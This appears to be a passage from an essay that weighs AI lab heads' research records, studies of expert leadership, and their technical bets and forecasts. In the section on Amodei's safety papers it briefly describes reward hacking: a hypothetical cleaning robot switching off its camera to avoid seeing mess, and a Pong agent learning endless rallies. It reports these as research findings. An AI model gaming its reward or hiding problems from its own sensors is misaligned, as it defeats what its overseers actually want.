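In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is usually the senior person who supervised it. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, tested these customs using a collection of 1.6 million papers. Scientists who write in LaTeX often define their own shorthand commands and reuse them for years, so the commands in a joint paper give a rough idea of who wrote which part. In computer science, the first author contributed most, and contributions declined down the author list. In economics, where authors are mostly listed alphabetically, position made little difference. Across all fields, first authors concentrated on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. The method probably overstates senior people's contributions, because they have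 had longer to build up commands.

*Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) describes a similar pattern in authors' own accounts of their contributions. Last authors usually ranked second in overall contribution but did the least experimental work. So when a lab head is listed last on a paper, the best first guess is that they helped choose the question and interpret the answer, while someone else ran the experiments.

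An author list is sometimes a poor guide to who did the work. Some large teams list everyone alphabetically, as Baidu's did in 2015 for *Deep Speech 2*, a speech-recognition paper whose first author is Amodei. *Authorship ethics* (2021) cites a survey in which 32 per cent of respondents would give first place to whoever needed it for their career. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) discusses "gift" authorship, which includes adding a senior colleague who contributed too little to the work. Gift authorship is the bigger worry with lab heads, because they are the senior colleagues people have most reason to please.

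A contribution statement, in which the team writes down who did what, is better evidence than the order of names. But Pei and colleagues point out that these statements are self-reported, and that the corresponding or senior author often decides what goes into them. A lab head may therefore have approved their own credit. It seems sensible to trust a statement more when it gives the lab head a modest role than when it gives them a major one.

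### Why citation counts mislead

Citation counts look more objective, and the most common summary of them is the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. But every author gets full credit for every citation. Suppose one researcher has forty papers, each with fifty authors and 400 citations, and another has twenty papers, each with two authors and 100 citations. The first has an h-index of 40 and the second an h-index of 20. If we divide each paper's citations by its number of authors, the first researcher's h-index falls to 8 and the second's stays at 20.

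Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared the rankings of 1,000 highly cited scientists in each of four fields by h-index and by scientific awards. On a scale where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated, the average agreement fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. In one set of data on physicists, many of whom belong to collaborations of thousands, it fell to zero. When citations were divided among each paper's authors, the average in 2019 was 0.32. Awards are an imperfect standard too, but the decline is hard to explain unless growing author lists have made the h-index less informative.

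Dividing credit equally is also inaccurate, because it gives the leader of a project the same credit as someone who ran one test. Derek de Solla Price, who proposed equal division, wanted it only where there was no evidence to the contrary, and a contribution statement is such evidence. Citation counts also don't show whether the people citing a paper agreed with it, since a paper that corrects an earlier result raises the earlier paper's count by one, just as a paper that confirms it does.

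### Doing research, supervising it and funding it

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, help write or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Raising money or generally supervising a research group is not enough on its own. Machine learning has looser customs, but the distinction between contributing to research and only funding or overseeing it is useful for judging lab heads.

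Someone who has done research has shown that they could judge technical evidence first-hand, at least at the time. Supervising research takes skill in choosing problems and people, which is closer to a lab head's daily work. Funding research takes money and a willingness to risk it on an idea.

Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for its predecessor, GPT-2. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a million billion operations a second for a day.) Altman was chief executive, so he presumably deserves some credit for the decision to approve that. He is not among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, which seems right, because approving the budget for an experiment is different from carrying it out.

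### A worked example: the scaling laws paper

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is one of the papers people most often mention when they credit Amodei with technical foresight. Amodei is the last of its ten authors. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are listed first, as equal contributors, and they led the research, according to the paper's contribution statement. Other authors built the software, prepared the text datasets, or ran comparisons with an older kind of network. Amodei's full entry in the statement is that he "provided guidance throughout the project".

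The team trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and measured how well each predicted text. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the next token, a word or piece of a word, that actually appears. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss $L$ depended on the number of parameters $N$ like this:

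$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Each doubling of the model multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. If the loss starts at 3.0, one doubling lowers it to 2.85, and the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 5.0 to 5.8 per cent. Halving the loss by size alone would take a model about nine thousand times as large. But the gains, though small, were very regular. The team found similar curves for the amount of data and computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network had little effect. A lab could therefore estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying to train it.

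Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a lab with more computation should use most of it to train a larger model, with the best model size growing as the 0.73 power of computation. With a hundred times the computation, a lab would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data.

This advice did not hold up. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the model and the data should grow at about the same rate. With the same hundredfold increase, each would grow about tenfold. Arthur Mensch, now of Mistral, was the third author. The team called its model Chinchilla, and its results differed enough from the earlier ones that later papers, such as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), tried to explain why.

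The broader finding, that loss falls smoothly with scale, has held up much better. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) is one of many attempts to explain why it happens, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) investigates what changes the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their equations must fail at some point, because two of them gave contradictory predictions at very large scales. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, a few months later, used about 3,640. They also said that lower loss might not lead to better performance on useful tasks, and that this should be tested.

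Amodei was involved from beginning to end in a result that changed how labs spend their money, and he was senior enough to guide the people who found it. That is good evidence that he understood it early. But "guidance" could mean proposing the question, arguing over every graph, or meeting the team once a fortnight. It gives no reason to think that he ran the experiments or derived the equations, so "Amodei discovered scaling laws" would be an exaggeration.

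In the contribution statement of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) credit Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. Amodei's part was more to recognise the idea and build on it, which may be the more relevant skill for running a lab.

### Amodei's other papers

Amodei's role in GPT-3 was much larger. He and Sutskever are the last two names on the paper, where supervisors usually appear, so a reader going by author order alone would badly underestimate his role. According to the contribution statement, Amodei "designed and led the research" and was among the few people who built the training system, ran the main training experiments, implemented the tests and wrote the paper. The work is clearly about capability. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than earlier models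 built in the same way, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. The approach held up so well that most of today's frontier labs are built on it. The paper also includes sections on misuse and bias, which other people led.

His best-known safety paper is four years older. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, share the first place between Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google. They set out five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents, using an imaginary cleaning robot:

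- It knocks over a vase because going through it is faster (side effects).
- It switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away something valuable because asking people about every object would take too long (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It applies habits from the office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

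The paper proposes experiments and reports no new results, so it can't be right or wrong in the way the scaling paper can. A fair test is whether other people found its list of problems useful, and they did. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, call it a commonly cited taxonomy and apply three of its problems to real cases to look for what such frameworks miss. Their paper is partly a criticism, but people seldom examine a list this closely unless others are using it.

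Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then worked on a way to teach a system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Amodei is last of six authors. There is no contribution statement, so we should assume supervision and not much more. In their method, a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices by giving every clip a score $R$, with

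$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance. The main system then trains to get high scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The team also ran into a form of reward hacking. When they collected all the human judgements at the start of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

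The method held up very well, and labs later used it to turn raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions. It is hard to classify as either safety or capability research because it gives people more control over what a system does and also made the systems far easier to sell. The paper could serve as an example for people who think safety research often speeds up the race, as well as for those who think safety and usefulness go together.

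Amodei co-authored two more safety papers in 2018, on ways for people to supervise systems that are hard to check directly. One proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei said "I mainly work on safety" and described a team of himself and Paul Christiano, which agrees with the papers. So his record contains substantial work on both safety and capability, most of it from 2016 to 2020. He has been running a company for most of the time since, and knowing exactly how to train a model in 2020 is probably of limited help in 2026.

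### Hassabis

Hassabis's early papers are about the brain. In the best-known experiment, Hassabis and colleagues asked people with amnesia to imagine new situations, such as lying on a white beach in a tropical bay. The patients had damage to the hippocampus, a region that people mostly associated with memory. *From memory to prospection* recounts that their imagined scenes lacked spatial coherence and that some patients could imagine only the sky. This suggested that the brain uses some of the same machinery to remember the past and imagine the future.

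Other groups found similar problems in other patients, and *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites two of these groups alongside Hassabis. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* mentions exceptions and a published dispute. One patient, P01, had lost half the volume of both hippocampi but could still imagine scenes normally. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) tested a second patient with similar damage to see whether P01 was a fluke. They noted that both patients still had some activity in what remained of the hippocampus, which might explain the exception. The finding seems to have held up overall, with its limits better understood.

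Hassabis's place in the author list changes at DeepMind. A 2013 paper on a program that learned to play Atari video games has seven authors, and he is not among them, although he was running the company. He is last of 19 on the longer version, published in *Nature* in 2015, and last of 20 on the 2016 paper about AlphaGo, the system that learned to play Go at a professional level. His absence in 2013 is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that DeepMind did not automatically put its boss on every paper. Both lines of work lasted. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tested their own method on the same seven Atari games.

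AlphaFold is the strongest item in any lab head's record. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) has 34 authors, with John Jumper first and Demis Hassabis last. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper*, describes the two as running the team and reports hearing "I alphafolded it" almost every day. According to Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 for AlphaFold2 and protein design*, more than two million people in 190 countries have used the system. If it didn't work, some of them would very likely have noticed.

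The Nobel Prize is strong evidence that AlphaFold mattered and that Hassabis was one of its leaders, but it doesn't show how much of the science was his. Half the prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*). A Nobel Prize can have at most three winners, so with Baker as one of them, at least 32 of the AlphaFold paper's 34 authors had to be left out. Pei and colleagues also recall the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that credit tends to go to scientists who are already famous.

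None of this work is mainly about safety. It shows exceptional ability, especially at choosing problems and assembling people to solve them. It is also more recent than Amodei's. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) lists Hassabis second to last, just before Jumper.

### Sutskever, Liang and the other researchers

On research alone, Sutskever has the best claim to have shaped the methods that frontier labs use. In 2012 he was second of three authors on AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs so much better than its rivals that it converted much of the field to deep learning. Two years later he was first author of a paper on translating between languages with neural networks. Researchers have since replaced the kind of network he used but kept the idea of reading one sequence of words and producing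 another. He was also 15th of the 20 authors on AlphaGo. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits him with advocating scaling early and advising five of the team. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" only thanks him for discussions and feedback.

Nearly all of that is capability research. The main exception is a December 2023 OpenAI paper on "weak-to-strong generalization", which Sutskever wrote with eleven others. The team trained a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong model did better than the weaker one, but worse than it could have if trained on correct answers. Outsiders have had very little new work to judge since he founded SSI.

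Liang Wenfeng is harder to assess because DeepSeek's main technical reports list well over a hundred people, Liang among them, and such lists show almost nothing about what any one person did. Liang is also named near the end of shorter author lists, including that of a February 2025 paper on processing long texts with less computation. The most informative credit is on the paper about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which *Nature* published in September 2025 with Liang as corresponding author. Under ICMJE's rules, the corresponding author takes primary responsibility for dealing with the journal and should be available after publication to answer critics, so Liang was at least willing to stand behind the work in public.

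DeepSeek trained R1 to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers, and released the model for anyone to download, so others could check its performance. Liang is unusual among the lab heads in having recent capability papers, but they don't settle whether he is a working scientist or an involved and technically literate owner.

Yang Zhilin's and Mensch's research is about capability. Yang was joint first author on two influential language-model papers in 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet, though later models have overtaken both. Mensch's main contribution is the Chinchilla paper, which is still important. It corrected Kaplan and colleagues and kept labs from building models too large for their data.

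### Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg

Altman has published essays and blog posts about AI but no research papers in the usual sense. His name is among the more than two hundred on OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, but the report lists a large part of the company's staff, so being named there doesn't show that someone did research.

Musk has no notable AI research papers. He is the first author of a 2019 paper on brain implants, and the only other author listed is "Neuralink", the company he founded to make them. The company name stands in for the engineers who presumably did most of the work. Anyone going by author order would conclude that Musk was the main scientist, so author order is not a reliable guide to a lab head's contribution.

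Zuckerberg appears to have published no research. He wrote the first version of Facebook, which took real programming skill, and he has written public letters about Meta's plans for AI. So the three business-first heads have essentially no research record in AI. This is a reason to doubt that they can judge technical claims on their own, though they may have learned a lot from years of working with people who can.

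### Does a good record say anything about integrity?

One objection to judging lab heads by their research is that it measures ability rather than trustworthiness. AlphaFold would predict protein structures just as well if Hassabis broke every promise he made, and the curves in the scaling paper would look the same whoever had guided the team. Even the choice of subject is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Amodei's safety papers make it likely that he thought AI safety was important in 2016, when there was little money in saying so. But people can care about a problem and still give way once acting on it requires sacrifice.

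Defenders of researchers can reply that publishing exposes a person to correction. Other people can repeat the experiment, and if the result was wrong or dishonest, they may say so in print and name the author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires anyone listed as an author to accept accountability for the work's accuracy and integrity. Someone who has spent years open to public correction may get into the habit of checking claims before making them, and will have a record of claims that outsiders can examine.

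This reply has some force, but it depends on who does the correcting. In the scaling case, a rival lab found the mistake. That shows the system works, but we learn little about Amodei from it, except that he had put his name to a claim precise enough to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues' warnings about their own equations are slightly better evidence, because nobody forced them to include any. The follow-up to P01 is better still, since Hassabis and two colleagues looked for a second case that might have damaged his own theory. Even so, the question was about amnesia, no fortune depended on the answer, and most scientists would probably have done the same.

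Scientists' claims also become harder to check once they run a lab. Many of their most important claims are then about unreleased models, internal tests and future plans, which no referee sees. Amodei and Hassabis were much easier to correct as scientists than they are as executives, so their papers give more reason to trust what they said then than what they say now. The business-first heads were never open to correction as scientists, so outsiders can check only their forecasts and promises.

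## What studies of expert leaders in other fields found

A good research record doesn't show that someone can run an organisation. Researchers have tested whether the two go together by comparing expert-led universities, hospitals, basketball teams and technology companies with others of the same kind. The results mostly favour the expert-led ones, though the advantage ranges from large to barely detectable.

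### Universities and hospitals

The management scholar Amanda Goodall has done much of this work. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she studied 157 heads of 55 British universities. She measured each head's scholarship by lifetime citations and adjusted the counts for discipline, because a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She measured each university's research performance by how many of its departments got top grades in the national reviews of research quality in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

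Universities whose heads in the early 1990s were more highly cited improved more by 2001. Ten extra points on Goodall's citation scale went with a gain of about 2.4 more top-rated departments. Heads of the five universities that improved most averaged 13.6 points, and heads of the five that improved least averaged 3.1. The link was clear between 1992 and 1996 but not statistically significant between 1996 and 2001. Goodall suggests that a leader may need more than five years to change a university. That is plausible, but then it is odd that the effect appeared within four years in the first period.

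Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, found something similar among 169 heads of 58 American economics departments. When a new head had one standard deviation more citations, the department's output in leading journals later rose by half a standard deviation more. The number of papers the head had published made no difference once they took citations into account, and the benefit of extra citations levelled off among the most cited heads. They warn that they can't establish cause and effect.

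The hospital evidence is weaker. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) covers the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) in a magazine's 2009 rankings. Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the data cover only one year, and part of the index comes from an opinion survey of physicians, who may think better of a hospital run by another physician.

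Goodall wrote in 2011 that her results did not prove that doctors make more effective leaders. She says in a summary of her later book *Credible* that hospitals led by physicians "outperform" those run by general managers, and that being a competent general manager is "insufficient". Her more cautious 2011 wording fits the hospital data better.

### Two problems with these comparisons

Successful organisations may attract experts. A famous hospital can choose among many candidates and may prefer an eminent physician, in which case the success came first. Experts may also choose organisations that are already improving and get credit for gains that would have happened without them.

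Goodall partly addressed the first problem by measuring university heads' citations several years before the universities' results. She also checked whether universities that did well in 1992 had more highly cited heads in 2001, and found no significant link. This doesn't address the second problem, because a university already improving in 1992 could have attracted a distinguished scholar that year and kept improving. Comparing each university before and after a change of head would be a better test, but her citation data did not go back far enough to do this fully.

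Economists often handle both problems with a method called difference-in-differences. Let $E$ be the performance of organisations that replace an expert with a non-expert, and $C$ the performance of similar organisations that replace one non-expert with another. The estimated effect of losing the expert is

$$(E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose a company that loses an expert goes from 50 patents a year to 40, while a similar company goes from 50 to 55. The estimated effect is −15 patents a year. Permanent differences between the companies cancel out, so it doesn't matter if experts tend to work at better ones. But the second problem remains unless both companies were following the same trend beforehand. Researchers therefore check the earlier years, or look at leaders who died, fell ill or retired, since the timing of those departures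 probably has little to do with how the organisation was doing.

### Basketball coaches

Sport is convenient for studying leaders because coaches change jobs often and results are public. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) examined 68 National Basketball Association (NBA) coaches over a combined 219 seasons of coaching between 1996 and 2003. Teams whose coach had once been an all-star player had winning percentages 5.9 to 11.4 points higher, depending on the controls used, or about five to nine extra wins in a normal 82-game season.

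A study of NBA coaches compared each team's results under different coaches, allowing for spending on players, and found that teams improved within the first year of hiring a former NBA player as coach. Recovery from an unlucky season is a less likely explanation, because teams about to hire a former player had similar past records to teams about to hire a coach who had never played in the league.

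The result also held in a check using instrumental variables, which are facts that should influence which coach a team gets but not otherwise affect whether it wins, such as whether the coach was born in the team's state. But only 16 of the coaches were former all-stars, so the finding rests on a small group.

Later work on the NBA is divided:

- *Where the Stars Still Shine* (2022) supports the original result, and attributes it to former all-stars being role models and better at training and motivating players.
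- Zhou, He and Deng (2024), in *Why do leaders matter?*, used three decades of data. Former players did no better than other coaches in the regular season, but did do better in the playoffs, mainly because of those who had played as guards.
- Schleu, Klasmeier and colleagues (2024), in *The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA*, collected the careers of all 329 head coaches up to 2020. Being one standard deviation better as a player went with being only 0.13 standard deviations better as a coach.

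Some of this disagreement may come from the definitions, since having played in the league is a much lower standard than having been an all-star. But Schleu and colleagues also tested one proposed explanation, that great players are better at putting together a winning line-up, and found no evidence for it. Their earlier study of German football found no systematic link between playing and coaching success, and they cite research outside sport that found a negative link.

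Some researchers who study expert leaders think success carries over only as far as the old and new jobs need the same skills. A former basketball player, for example, has little use for a good jump shot as a coach. Research and running an AI lab probably have more skills in common than playing and coaching do, though not the skills needed to raise money or negotiate for chips.

### Chief executives who hold patents

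*Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2020) is probably the closest thing to a study of AI labs, because it covers American high-technology companies. About one in five had a chief executive with at least one patent in their own name. In a 2018 version, which covered 543 companies and 150 inventor chief executives, Islam and Zein found that companies led by inventors produced about 35 per cent more patents the following year. The link was much stronger when the chief executive's own patents had been influential.

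Chief executives who are inventors seem to steer their companies towards fields they know. In a 2019 summary of the final article, Islam and Zein report 36 per cent more patents in the fields where the chief executive had personal experience, each worth on average $10.6 million more than the company's other patents. The 2018 version gave these figures as 22 per cent and $549,000. The dollar estimate grew nearly twentyfold between versions, so it must depend heavily on the method, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

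To test for cause, Islam and Zein looked at chief executives who left because of ill health or in a succession announced well in advance. Innovation fell when a non-inventor replaced an inventor, compared with similar companies that replaced one non-inventor with another. In the 2018 version of the paper, this test used only 15 departures. Such departures are probably not timed to fit a company's research plans, but a board might still choose a non-inventor because it already plans to do less research. Islam and Zein reply that few inventors could run a large company, so many boards had little choice.

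Bostan and Mian (2018), in *Inventor CEOs and Firm Innovation*, used separate data and also found better results under inventor CEOs, including when they compared the same company over time. These companies produced more highly cited patents but also more patents that nobody cited, which suggests that inventor CEOs tolerate failure. *The value of managerial ability and general ability for inventor CEOs* (2021) reports less innovation under inventors who scored higher on managerial ability. Good managers may cancel more of the speculative projects, but that is a guess.

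### Business degrees and wages

These studies are all about performance. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) comes closer to measuring how leaders treat other people. It compared chief executives who had a business degree with those without, using data on about 9,900 listed American companies and official records of Danish ones. Within five years of a chief executive with a business degree replacing one without, wages were 6 per cent lower in the United States and 3 per cent lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. The return on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. Output, investment and productivity did not rise, so the extra profit seems to have come out of the workers' share.

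This design is the most convincing of the group. The companies had been on similar paths before the appointment, and the results were much the same when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. Because boards choose the successor, Acemoglu and colleagues also compared companies by how many directors had a master's degree in business when the old chief executive retired. Boards with more such directors were much more likely to pick a business graduate, but their companies had not been on a different path before then.

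Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a Danish company's products rose unexpectedly. A 10 per cent rise in value added per worker led to a 1.7 per cent rise in wages under managers without a business degree, but no rise under business graduates. In the 2022 version of the paper, they argued that business education itself, and not just the kind of person who chooses it, causes the difference.

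The study is weak evidence against the business-first lab heads, because most of them don't have business degrees. Altman and Zuckerberg have no degrees, so they would be in the same group as Amodei and Hassabis. Musk would count as a business graduate because his economics degree is from the Wharton School, and so would Nadella, who has a master's degree in business. The study is therefore better evidence about business schools than about entrepreneurs, but it does show that a leader's training can change who benefits from an organisation without changing how much it produces.

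### Shockley and Grove

William Shockley is a counterexample to the idea that great scientists make good leaders. He shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, soon after starting a semiconductor company in California. He was very good at spotting talent, and his recruits included Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore. But he treated them with suspicion, and once wanted employees to take lie-detector tests after a minor injury at work. He also shifted effort from silicon transistors to a four-layer diode he had invented, which proved very hard to manufacture.

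In 1957, eight of William Shockley's leading scientists and engineers asked his company's backer to put someone else in charge. When that failed, they left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company never became profitable.

With the diode, Shockley steered his company towards the field he knew best, as leaders in Islam and Zein's study did on average, but it went badly. He later used his fame to promote racist claims about intelligence, which is some evidence against Amodei's view that scientists are unusually responsible.

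Andy Grove had a doctorate in chemical engineering and had written a textbook on semiconductors. He worked at Fairchild, then joined Noyce and Moore at Intel when they founded it in 1968. In the mid-1980s, Grove and Moore took Intel out of memory chips, its original business, because Japanese companies were winning the market, and concentrated on microprocessors. Intel's annual sales rose from about $2 billion to more than $25 billion while Grove was chief executive, from 1987 to 1998. Shockley was also an expert, but he held on to his diode, so expertise can't explain why Grove could give up the product his company was built on.

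Grove's record on candour is more mixed. In 1994, a mathematician publicised a flaw that made Intel's Pentium chip occasionally get divisions wrong. Intel had already found the flaw but had not told its customers. It estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for people who could show they needed a replacement. After weeks of complaints, Grove apologised and offered a replacement to anyone who asked, which cost Intel $475 million. Others disputed the estimate, but even if it was right, many customers wanted to decide for themselves whether the risk mattered. Intel's technical expertise may have made this harder for the company to see.

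### What carries over to AI labs

Universities and technology companies resemble frontier labs more than basketball teams do, because they depend on specialists who can leave. Evidence from them makes it fairly likely that a research background helps a lab head somewhat. Recent expertise may help more. Goodall, McDowell and Singell found weak evidence that department heads did better when their best-known work was newer, and Islam and Zein found stronger results for chief executives who were still inventing. That would favour Hassabis over Amodei, whose main papers are older.

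However, these studies classify organisations by whether the leader is an expert, and don't compare expert leaders with non-experts who have an excellent chief scientist. That is the relevant comparison for Altman, so the results may exaggerate what a lab loses by having a business-first head.

They also measure the wrong outcomes for judging integrity. The hospital index includes death rates and patient safety, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure wages, but the other outcomes are research grades, publications, patents, profits and wins. None of these measures shows whether leaders told the truth or kept a promise when it was against their own interests. In the earlier formula, the studies help estimate ability, $a$, but give almost no information about $p$, the chance that the person acts in your interest.

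This gap matters less for hospitals, where better performance mostly means fewer patients die. A frontier lab that performs better may release a more capable model sooner, which is not always good for the public.

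## Whose technical bets and forecasts came true

Comparing what lab heads said AI would do with what it did tests their technical judgement more directly than studies of other industries do. The most expensive technical bet any of them made was on scaling.

### The bet on scaling

The scaling hypothesis is that a fairly simple AI system will keep getting better at all kinds of intellectual work if developers train larger versions on more data. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalls how unlikely this seemed in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph. He and his colleagues had measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that it would continue for models that cost $1 billion, at least 100,000 times as much.

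Statements made at the time are better evidence than later recollections, because people tend to remember having been right. The earliest is from Sutskever, who said in a 2014 conference talk on his translation work that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big neural network on a big dataset. *AI and Compute*, which Amodei wrote with Danny Hernandez for OpenAI in May 2018, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, and argued that people should prepare for far more capable systems. The scaling-laws paper came out in January 2020.

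The business-first heads also bet early on scale. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019, the month Altman became chief executive, OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing, and by July Altman had secured $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei had left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leadership, so he had little reason to flatter it, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the leadership was "on board" with scaling when many people inside and outside the company were not.

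Altman probably got much of his confidence from Sutskever and Amodei, who both worked for him. That supports the view that a business-first head can make a good technical bet by listening to the right researchers. But Zuckerberg's chief scientist was LeCun, who had the opposite view of scaling. In October 2020, LeCun compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon. In January 2022, he said more specifically that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn from text that when you push a table, the object on top moves with it. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year.

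LeCun's broader claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence has not been disproved, partly because it has no deadline. Kahn reports that LeCun said at Davos he could not imagine building agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) without an ability to predict the consequences of their actions. Coding agents were already in wide use by then. Either they can work without that ability or they had learned enough of it from text, and neither possibility helps his argument much. His observation that there were still no domestic robots was stronger evidence for his view.

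Hassabis is harder to place. VandeHei, summarising Roose, writes that he "got LLMs wrong" (LLMs are large language models). VandeHei's evidence includes the scientist-governed lab that Hassabis had expected, but that was a mistake about politics. The relevant charge is that he doubted the scaling laws, and DeepMind's own work makes it look overstated:

- In late 2020, about half a year after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind trained a language model called Gopher. It was larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind published the work a year later, with Hassabis among the many authors.
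- In early 2022, its Chinchilla team corrected OpenAI's advice on how to scale.
- In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it described a chatbot called Sparrow, which it did not release to the public.

Hassabis funded Gopher, DeepMind's large language model, so he had not dismissed the approach. But he was late, because OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February 2019, and he didn't foresee how much the public would want a chatbot that still made mistakes. He has since said in interviews that language turned out to contain more knowledge about the world than he had expected. Some of his doubts seem more justified now than in 2020. Recent models rely heavily on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and on using more computation for each answer, and AlphaGo used versions of both.

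Sutskever and Amodei were right early, Altman backed them with money, Hassabis hedged, and LeCun has been wrong so far. A research background doesn't explain who was right, since Sutskever, Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun all have one. This was also only one bet, and being right about it is almost a requirement for running a frontier lab today. Someone with equally good judgement who backed a different method in 2019 would probably not be running one.

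### Public forecasts and their outcomes

Lab heads have also made many public forecasts, and disputes about them often depend on the exact wording. The table covers some of the best known. Altman made his in three essays (*Moore's Law for Everything*, *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*) and a post on X. Musk made his on X and at Davos, Zuckerberg on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Suleyman in the *Financial Times*. Anthropic included its forecast in its advice to the White House.

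| Who and when | What they forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Right |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
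| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", AI that can do the work of a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Probably wrong, though coding agents improved quickly |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In two to four years, models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | March 2029 at the latest | Open |
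| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Right; AI has solved long-open mathematical problems |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
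| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might be" 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | A 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade | End of 2030 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, perhaps in 2026 and "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar computer tasks within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open |

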